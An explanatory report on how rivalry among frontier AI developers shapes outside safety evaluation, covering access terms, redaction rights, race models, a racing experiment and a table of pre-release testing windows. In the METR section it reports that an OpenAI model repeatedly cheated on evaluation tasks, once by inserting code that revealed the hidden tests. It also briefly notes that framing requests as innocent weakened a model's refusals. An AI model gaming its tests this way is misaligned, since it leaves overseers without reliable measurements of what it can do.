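# How competition between AI developers affects their cooperation with outside evaluators and safety researchers

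## Who the outside organisations are and what working with them costs a developer

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of these frontier developers releases a model, its own staff test what the model can do, for instance whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many developers also bring in external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety practices. University groups and other researchers also work with developers on longer studies of how to make models safe.

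Much of this cooperation is voluntary, and the companies involved compete to release first. That competition might reduce cooperation, since outside testing takes staff time, exposes secrets and can delay a launch. It might also encourage cooperation if customers prefer a model that outsiders have checked, or if one company's promise leads another to match it.

Cooperation with outsiders is separate from a developer's spending on its own safety work. A company can double its internal testing staff and give outsiders nothing in the same year. It is also separate from cooperation between developers, who pool their practices through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025). Rivals can work together without giving any outsider access to a model. The distinction between internal and outside work is sometimes less clear. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer's own staff could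 carry out an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. This report counts such assessments as internal because the staff still work for the developer.

### The organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete unaided and assesses whether a model could escape its developer's control. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests whether models have the virology and practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a bioweapon. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group through which evaluators agree on common working conditions.

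Governments have set up their own testing bodies. The UK's began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the name change, argues that a state body can build national security information into its tests in a way that others cannot. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives guidance to outside evaluators.

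Academic safety researchers mostly study what a test can prove and what access it requires. They include Stephen Casper of MIT and Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford. Reuel said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well.

All of these are public-interest organisations, meaning non-profits, academic groups or government institutes that exist for public benefit and not for the developer's profit. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to comply, used to be one. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It has raised money from investors and is building software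 to monitor AI agents, but it has also reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission first. It now belongs with the commercial evaluators, though it doesn't fit neatly. The consulting firm Accenture is clearly a commercial evaluator. Anthropic chose it in September 2026 to supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to its systems and people. NPR noted that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools.

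Payment does not cleanly separate the two groups. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, though some decline. SecureBio asks developers to cover its costs on some engagements and takes nothing on others. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those developers. A non-profit can therefore depend on the company it is testing even if it takes no fee.

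### One evaluation from contract to publication

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited set of customers on 26 June 2026, is a good case to follow because METR and SecureBio both tested it before release and published accounts of their testing. OpenAI and the UK institute have described how they usually handle the early steps.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start work. They may publish for research purposes once OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text. In the sample clauses OpenAI published, its confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model and anything the assessor created or discovered by using one.

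Staff at the AI Security Institute then write, review and approve their tests, and even a draft of the report, before they receive the model, so that they can start testing immediately.

Next, the developer has to give the evaluator access to the model and help with testing it. OpenAI staff had to do this work for METR and SecureBio in the weeks before GPT-5.6 Sol launched. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) and a "railfree" version, which has no filters around it and has not learned to refuse harmful requests. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that ordinary users often cannot see. OpenAI provided a guide to running the model inside its Codex coding tool and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. According to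 SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several checkpoints, switched off its biological content filters and suggested ways to get the best performance from the model.

METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that an OpenAI model could complete half the time. The model cheated repeatedly, in one case by putting code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. Its independent judgement that the model was not far beyond the state of the art rested partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and that only OpenAI could supply.

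The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to act on them. The developer then reviews the evaluator's text. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had disclosed the same kind of review for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

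A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to have information removed from an evaluator's report before publication. The removals can be minor. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that details of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report had been removed from the group's report on GPT-5, and that none of this affected the conclusions. SecureBio says a developer may mark confidential business information for removal from SecureBio's reports, but may not strike out results to hide poor performance. This gives developers less control than the general approval right in OpenAI's sample clauses, though the signed contract would presumably decide any dispute.

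Finally, the developer summarises the outside results in its system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that it publishes with a model. The evaluator may also publish its own account. SecureBio continued its work after GPT-5.6 Sol's release to its first customers. It tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

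### Three parts of access

The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend on the access it receives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time, and grades use of the model by depth.

| Depth | What the evaluator can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
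| Black-box | Send prompts and read what comes back, sometimes with raw chain of thought, earlier checkpoints or a version without refusal training | Ask a railfree model to plan a dangerous experiment and have biologists grade the answer |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability that the model gives each possible next word, train it further on the evaluator's own data, or view some internal activity | Retrain the model on a few hundred examples to learn whether a refused skill comes back |
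| White-box | See and change the model's full internal state, and train it towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing | Look for an internal signal that accompanies lying |

A bit of arithmetic shows why depth matters. Suppose that a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 100 answers will see nothing about 90% of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90. With grey-box access the evaluator can feed in that answer and read its probability directly. (This works only for answers that somebody thought to check.)

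Under this scheme, all the access to GPT-5.6 Sol that METR and SecureBio describe receiving was black-box, including their access to the version without guardrails. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

The information a developer shares with outside evaluators can cover training data, the settings and tools of the released product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. It can range from a yes-or-no assurance that internal tests do not contradict the outsider's findings to full transcripts. This information can affect how much an evaluation's results can be trusted. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist on GPT-5 made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

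Time means the evaluation window, the period an external evaluator has with a model before its release. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests by how long they take. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which add manual work, take one to two weeks, and full expert probing can take several weeks. Actual windows often last only days.

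Evaluators need time, information and access to the model, and more of one usually does not make up for too little of another. Extensive internal results are little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them, and some planted flaws are very hard to find from prompts alone, even with the whole training set. But seeing the model's word probabilities saves an evaluator days, because they can reach a firm result from fewer samples.

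### What the developer pays and what it gets

Staff time is the least visible demand on a developer. Staff have to negotiate terms, prepare model versions, answer technical questions, oversee access and read the draft. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may have few people who have set up secure access before, and that those people may not have time to do it. They don't estimate the hours involved, but they think shared standards and a single liaison officer would reduce them.

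Working with outsiders also puts a developer's secrets at risk. An outsider who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words can work out parts of its architecture. One who has details of the safety filters knows how to get round them, and a leak would give others that knowledge. Developers can limit the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, or letting evaluators read documents only on site. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to have only the information they need. These protections also take staff time.

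Delay is the drawback that commercial teams feel most directly. A long testing window can push back a release, and if the model keeps changing during that time, the version outsiders tested may differ from the one customers get.

The last drawback is bad publicity. METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had run on the same test setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of OpenAI's next flagship could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems. A developer that doesn't invite outside evaluators in avoids published findings like these, at least until it releases the model.

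In return, the developer learns about faults early. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to be as harmful as possible to see how bad misuse could get. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks, and OpenAI says it changed the process as a result and gave reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

The developer also gets expertise that its own staff may lack. In an assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) had three scientists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them talk to the model for about 22 hours. They found that presenting a request as innocent sometimes weakened the model's refusals.

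Working with outside evaluators also gives a developer credibility with customers and governments, because an outsider has less reason to flatter the product. It is less clear how much credibility, because the AI Security Institute itself considered the science too immature for an outside test to certify that a system is safe.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires. This inference seems weak, because a company's choice to volunteer for a short black-box test is little evidence that a month of deeper access would also be worthwhile.

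### How rivalry could shift the balance

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer can expect from releasing later or revealing more than its rivals. It could affect all of these costs and some of the gains.

The obvious way competition affects outside testing is through release dates. If a competitor is about to launch, each extra week of testing hurts the developer more, and the evaluation window is easy to shorten. A serious finding adds further delay because the problem takes time to fix. The pressure would ease if evaluators could do most of their work on an earlier, similar model. The AI Security Institute has considered this option, but nobody has settled how similar the models must be.

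Working with outside organisations also takes staff attention. Evaluators most want to talk to the engineers who know how to get the best out of a new model, but the developer needs those engineers for the launch at the same time. Crowding out is the loss of time, staff or priority for outside cooperation because of competition. It can happen without any hostility to evaluators, simply because staff are too busy.

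Secrecy matters more when rivals are close behind, because a leaked method would help them more. Evaluators who work for several developers are a particular worry because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A developer with this fear would only let outsiders prompt the model and would give them little information, however much time it allowed them.

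Concern for its reputation could make a developer either more or less willing to work with outside evaluators when it has competitors. A poor report does more damage when customers can switch to a competitor, but a good one also wins more business, and once several rivals publish outside results, a company with none will be expected to explain why. A developer can also try to get credit for allowing outside evaluation while limiting the risk of bad publicity, by keeping the right to approve what evaluators publish.

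## What race models and a laboratory experiment predict

Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of how much safety each rival developer gives up to win a race. None of these models includes an outside evaluator, but they are still relevant because outside testing usually slows a developer down, and the models show when being slow puts a developer at a disadvantage.

### Safety as a handicap

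Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known of these models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses only its safety level s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

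A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that raises its safety level a little has a safer AI if it wins, which happens one time in n when n teams all make the same choice. But it also wins less often. Its chance of winning falls at a rate of 1/μ per unit of safety, and each race lost this way costs it e × s, the gap between winning and watching a rival win. The gain and the loss balance when 1/n = e × s/μ. Each team therefore chooses s = μ/(n × e), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ set to 1, the chance of disaster comes out like this:

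| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be. Enmity also raises the risk, because losing is worse for a team that is hostile to the winner. A larger μ lowers the risk, because a team gains little by skipping safety when differences in skill decide the race. With μ at 4, five fully hostile teams run a 20% risk of disaster instead of 80%.

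Knowing how capable each team is can increase the risk. Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e, so a leader that chooses a higher level will be overtaken. A leader with a rival close behind therefore gives up nearly all of its safety. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 1, the average risk rises from 50% when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, to 67% when they know every team's.

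This result is awkward for external evaluators, because published capability measurements, such as METR's task-length estimates, show developers how close their rivals are. But the result compares public capabilities with total ignorance, and a real developer knows roughly how good its own model is. Working through the two-team case at an enmity of 0.5 gives a risk of about 56% if each team knows only its own capability and about 42% if all capabilities are public. So when teams already know their own capability, publishing the measurements can make the race safer.

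### Why restraint is hard to start alone

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield make the argument more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe the race as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each believes it does better by cutting corners. They don't think this outcome is inevitable, and they list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. These conditions apply easily to a developer's decision about whether to give outsiders a month's access to its next model.

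The developer is more likely to agree to wait if it trusts its rivals to wait too, expects to gain a lot when everybody does, and would lose little by being the only one to wait. Cooperation is also easier when a company gains little by releasing early while others wait, and when the companies all expect to suffer if nobody takes care, for instance because one accident would bring down harsh regulation on the whole industry.

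Outside evaluators could affect some of these conditions. A public record of the access each developer gave them would make it easier for rivals to trust one another, but only if it covered the quality of the access as well as whether it was given.

Lower enmity between developers would also help. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that direct collaboration, such as testing each other's models, would reduce hostility and give each company a stake in the other's safety. That may be right, but collaboration could also give developers a reason to do without external evaluators if a friendly competitor's test came to count as independent.

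### What the 2026 models add

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose once and never react to each other. Three groups of economists have since added market structure, a catastrophe that hits every company, and firms that respond over time.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of a developer's hurry comes from the prize for winning. In the model, three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Gan sets the share for safety research at 5%, and the rest serves customers, though the model leaves out the revenue from them. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future profits of all three. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize by 2.5.

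Gan measures the incentive to race by how much another month's delay would have to reduce danger before a developer accepted it. Danger here is the hazard added up over the whole period, and a hazard of 1% is roughly one percentage point of catastrophe risk when the total is small. If a common rule sets the pace for all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because it only has to make up for getting their money later. A racing developer needs a reduction of 8.3%, made up of the same 0.25% for waiting, 0.5% because the developer ignores the harm its speed could do to its two rivals, and 7.5% from the contest for the prize.

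In Gan's baseline, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down a little too, but the risk falls by only 27% as much as it does under the common rule.

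Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% danger at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do this. The prize therefore dominates partly because of an assumption. Whether it dominates also depends on how dangerous the race is. Averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes, the contest explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the danger at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

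If Gan's model is applied to outside testing, a two-week test would have to remove about 4% of the hazard before a racing developer thought it worth the wait, but only about 0.1% under a common rule. This comparison is rough because Gan models a delay in reaching a far more capable AI, which isn't the same as postponing one product. Gan also finds that developers respond to better safety by racing harder. When every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the share that goes to capability research rises from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, to about 54%, but by less than it would if developers didn't race harder. If outside researchers made safety work more productive, developers might offset some of that gain in the same way.

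Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about companies left to themselves. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. A disaster can happen only if the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

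The outcome depends on the size of the hazard of racing, averaged in a particular way over the race. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and a rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of top speed, is g. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain joint restraint, because either one gains by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, both racing and restraint are possible. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

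In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races straight away. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would earn more if both held back. Some executives say that they are in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked if he would back a pause that every competitor joined, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

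Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Outside safety researchers would help sustain restraint if their work sped up that progress, although the speed is an input to the model.

Secrecy, by contrast, makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its newest model for some time before release can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if the hidden period is short enough. This suggests that external evaluators could help by examining unreleased models and reporting on them promptly, which would shorten the hidden period. The *Precipice* model cannot represent this role.

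But more transparency is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Detection has to become faster still before both are willing to stop at once.

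*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The number of firms matters, much as it did for Armstrong and his co-authors. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk that success ends in disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from the AI it is trying to build.

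A merger wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. In Gan's model, new entrants bring their own computing power, and in one version each developer may devote a smaller share of its computing power to the race as the number of developers grows. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

### A worked example: choosing an evaluation window

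An invented example shows how competitive pressure could affect the evaluation window. Suppose that an evaluator with T days finds a serious fault with probability 1 − e^(−T/10), where e is the constant 2.718, not enmity. Each extra day adds less to the chance of finding the fault than the day before. If nobody tests the model, the developer can expect to lose $50 million from the fault, and society as a whole $200 million. Each day of delay costs c.

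The developer's total expected cost is $50 million × e^(−T/10) + c × T. Another day of testing lowers this total as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than c, so the developer's best window is T = 10 × ln(loss/(10c)). The same formula with the larger loss gives society's best window.

| Cost of a day's delay | Developer's best window | Chance of missing the fault | Society's best window | Chance of missing the fault |
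| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 16 days | 20% | 30 days | 5% |
| $2.5 million | 7 days | 50% | 21 days | 13% |
| $5 million | None | 100% | 14 days | 25% |

The developer goes from 16 days of testing to none only because each day of delay costs more. The model is no less dangerous, and nobody at the company has become more careless. Even when delay costs the least, the developer tests for about half as long as would be best for society, because three quarters of the harm falls on other people.

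In a close race, much of the cost of delay is business lost to rivals who release in the meantime. If that accounts for $4 million of the $5 million a day, a law that made every developer wait the same number of days would leave each one losing only the $1 million a day of postponed income, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. The same developer would then choose to wait 16 days out of self-interest. The table probably understates the gap between the developer's choice and what is best for society, because a sale that moves from one company to another is a loss to the first company but hardly a loss to society.

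The smooth curve overstates how much evaluators can find in a short window. Real evaluators spend the first days getting the model to run properly, so they may find almost nothing in two or three days. A developer that sees no results from short tests could reasonably conclude that they aren't worth offering.

### People playing the race for money

Models assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The researchers paired each participant with a stranger and asked both to act as companies competing for technological supremacy.

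In every round each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did:

| Own choice | Payoff if the rival plays Safe | Payoff if the rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only winners and players who tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

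Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether they faced a 90% maximum or a 60% maximum. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. Players with the 10% maximum chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and it had a much larger share of South African participants than the 60% group.

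The findings about competition come from analyses the researchers devised after their predictions failed. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. But in the model the researchers had registered in advance, which gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

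The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead tended to be more likely to choose it again. In a simpler regression that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

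A bigger obstacle to using the experiment as evidence about competition is that every participant had a rival, so it doesn't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI accident could hurt customers, competitors and strangers. And the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, with no customers, regulators or reputation to think about. At most, the experiment gives some support to the idea that people are more likely to cut corners when a rival does. If so, they might also be more cautious when a rival is.

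### How competition could raise standards

The race models mostly treat safety as an expense that brings a developer no benefit. But other areas of economics give reasons to expect rivals to seek inspection.

One reason is that buyers can't easily see how safe a model is. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that when sellers can't prove the quality of their goods, buyers will pay only for average quality, and the sellers of the best goods lose out. A trusted outside test fixes this. Suppose three developers have models that would score 90, 60 and 30 on such a test. If no scores are published, buyers treat each model as a 60, so the developer with a 90 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 45 for the other two, so the developer with a 60 publishes as well, and buyers can infer that the last model would score 30. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked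 out this logic separately in 1981. Fierce competition strengthens the incentive to publish, since a developer that stays silent loses more when its customers can easily leave.

Agreeing to a long outside test can signal that a developer is confident in its model. Such a developer expects a month of testing to delay it by a month and do little other harm. A developer that suspects its model is faulty also has to expect a damaging report, so it would rather avoid a long test. Customers who understand this can learn something from the length of the test before they read any results.

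All this requires customers who care about what is being tested. A bank that buys a coding agent has good reason to ask whether the agent stays within its permissions. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help make a virus, since the harm from a pandemic would fall mostly on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Buyers must also be able to tell a thorough test from a token one. If a developer can write "independently tested" after either two days or two months of testing, competition rewards the two-day test. A developer's right to approve the evaluator's text weakens the signal further, because readers can't tell whether a report mentions no faults because there were none or because the developer had them removed.

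Liability is a second route. In the worked example, a developer facing a delay cost of $5 million a day offered no window because it expected to bear only $50 million of the loss. If courts made it pay the full $200 million, it would offer 14 days. An outside test might also help the developer show in court that it had taken reasonable care, but the test can count against it if the report shows that the company knew about a fault and released the model anyway. Liability also deters less when the disaster is very large, since no company can pay more than it owns. Felstead accepts that the market or the fear of costly regulation could make safety profitable, but thinks fierce competition may distort the calculation.

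Rivals could also hold each other to a standard. Fudenberg and Koh show that two purely self-interested firms can keep to a safe pace if each holds back for as long as the other does and threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. This works as long as both earn more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. Developers might sustain long evaluation windows in a similar way. A company that matched a rival's longer window would also reduce what that rival loses by waiting, much as a law would. OpenAI's response to Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators in September 2026 is a recent precedent for matching.

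Matching is difficult because each company has to see what the other is doing. Competitors can easily see and match an announcement, but it is much harder for them to observe how many days an evaluator really had or how many of its questions went unanswered. Matching should therefore work better for public promises than for the quality of access.

Together, these arguments suggest that competition encourages short, visible tests for faults that would annoy paying customers. They also suggest that it discourages long tests, deep access, and work on dangers that mostly threaten people other than customers, unless liability is strong or rivals can check on each other. Much of the testing that METR and SecureBio do is the kind that competition would discourage.

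### From safety effort to outside cooperation

Even if a race reduces safety effort, it might not reduce cooperation with outsiders. *Racing to the Precipice* represents safety as a single number, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues uses a single budget. A real developer divides its safety effort among training methods, filters, security, its own tests and work with outsiders, and can cut one of these without cutting the others.

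A developer in a race might cut outside work first, since its own testers are much less likely to embarrass it or leak its secrets. But it could also rely on outsiders more. If its engineers are all working on the launch, paying a specialist to run the biology tests may be quicker than building a team. The share of safety work done outside could then rise while the total fell. None of these papers can predict which will happen, because none includes separate costs for inside and outside work or an estimate of how well one replaces the other.

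The race models also assume that safety work slows a developer down, which is true of only some cooperation. Testing the final version of an AI model can delay its release, but studying a model already on sale or giving a university a grant does not. A launch could still draw staff attention away from research programmes, but the race models don't include that effect.

Crowding out would also be hard to recognise from a fall in cooperation alone. A testing window can shrink because the evaluator has automated its tests, or because the new model is only a small update to one it has already examined. Evidence for the race explanation would have to link the change to rivals, for example by showing that windows shorten when a competitor is about to release a model and lengthen again when the pressure eases. The signalling argument instead implies that developers facing the strongest competition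 for cautious customers should publish the most outside results.

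## How long outside evaluators get before a release

Checking whether outside evaluators get less time when a rival is close requires knowing when an evaluator first got a model and when the developer released it. The release date is always public, but the date of first access often isn't.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a June 2026 list by the Substack author miclchen, is the fullest collection of these dates. Miclchen used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, then made spot checks and corrections, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the original sources. The entries for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Charnock and colleagues also report the short window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and add one for Claude Sonnet 4. The other rows below are based on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and METR's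 reports.

| Release | Model | Outside testers | Disclosed length | Weekdays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Recruited experts | About 10 weeks, inferred | Unknown |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | METR | 12 days | 9 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | About 5 |
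| 27 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | 10 to 15 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | 1 week | 5 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | 17 to 20 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute, Apollo | A week or less | 5 at most |
| 19 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | 9 to 11 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
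| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Not stated | 8 at most |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

The weekday column counts Monday to Friday, with no adjustment for public holidays. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the lower number covers the time from METR's first checkpoint to its preliminary results, and the higher number covers the time from that checkpoint to the day before launch. The table omits Microsoft's testing of GPT-5 because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not really an outside evaluator.

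These lengths don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI put METR's work on o3 at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. METR's six days with o1-preview are the difference between 3 and 9 September, but SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 include both the first and last days. Counted the same way, METR had seven days. A window also includes time not spent testing. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", or actively trying to make the model misbehave.

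### Have the windows shrunk?

Press reports have blamed competition for steadily shorter evaluation windows, which seems convincing if the comparison starts with GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Outside experts had roughly ten weeks to test GPT-4o before its launch. Compared with these figures, three working days in February 2026 looks like a sharp drop.

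But the early testers were doing a different job. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks what developers do about safety, an expert recruited for red-teaming typically probes the model for about ten hours, while a specialist evaluation team runs tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. A red-teaming programme can therefore stay open for months while each participant does little more than a day's work.

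METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, but that was probably an improvement on the year before. According to AI Lab Watch, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to get no special access for some time. The blog found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator, when Google DeepMind gave one to the UK institute. Google didn't give the testers a version without safety training or let them retrain the model.

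METR's time with OpenAI's models before release grew from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, two to three weeks for o3, and three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR may have needed less time for that last model because it had assessed GPT-5 only three months earlier and relied on the same kinds of evidence again.

The UK institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, spent eight days on Opus 4.5, and spent three working days on Opus 4.6. The eight days included a weekend, so the institute's time fell from six weekdays to three. If launch pressure at Anthropic had caused that drop, it would probably have cut CAISI's time as well, but CAISI had a week with each of the two Opus models.

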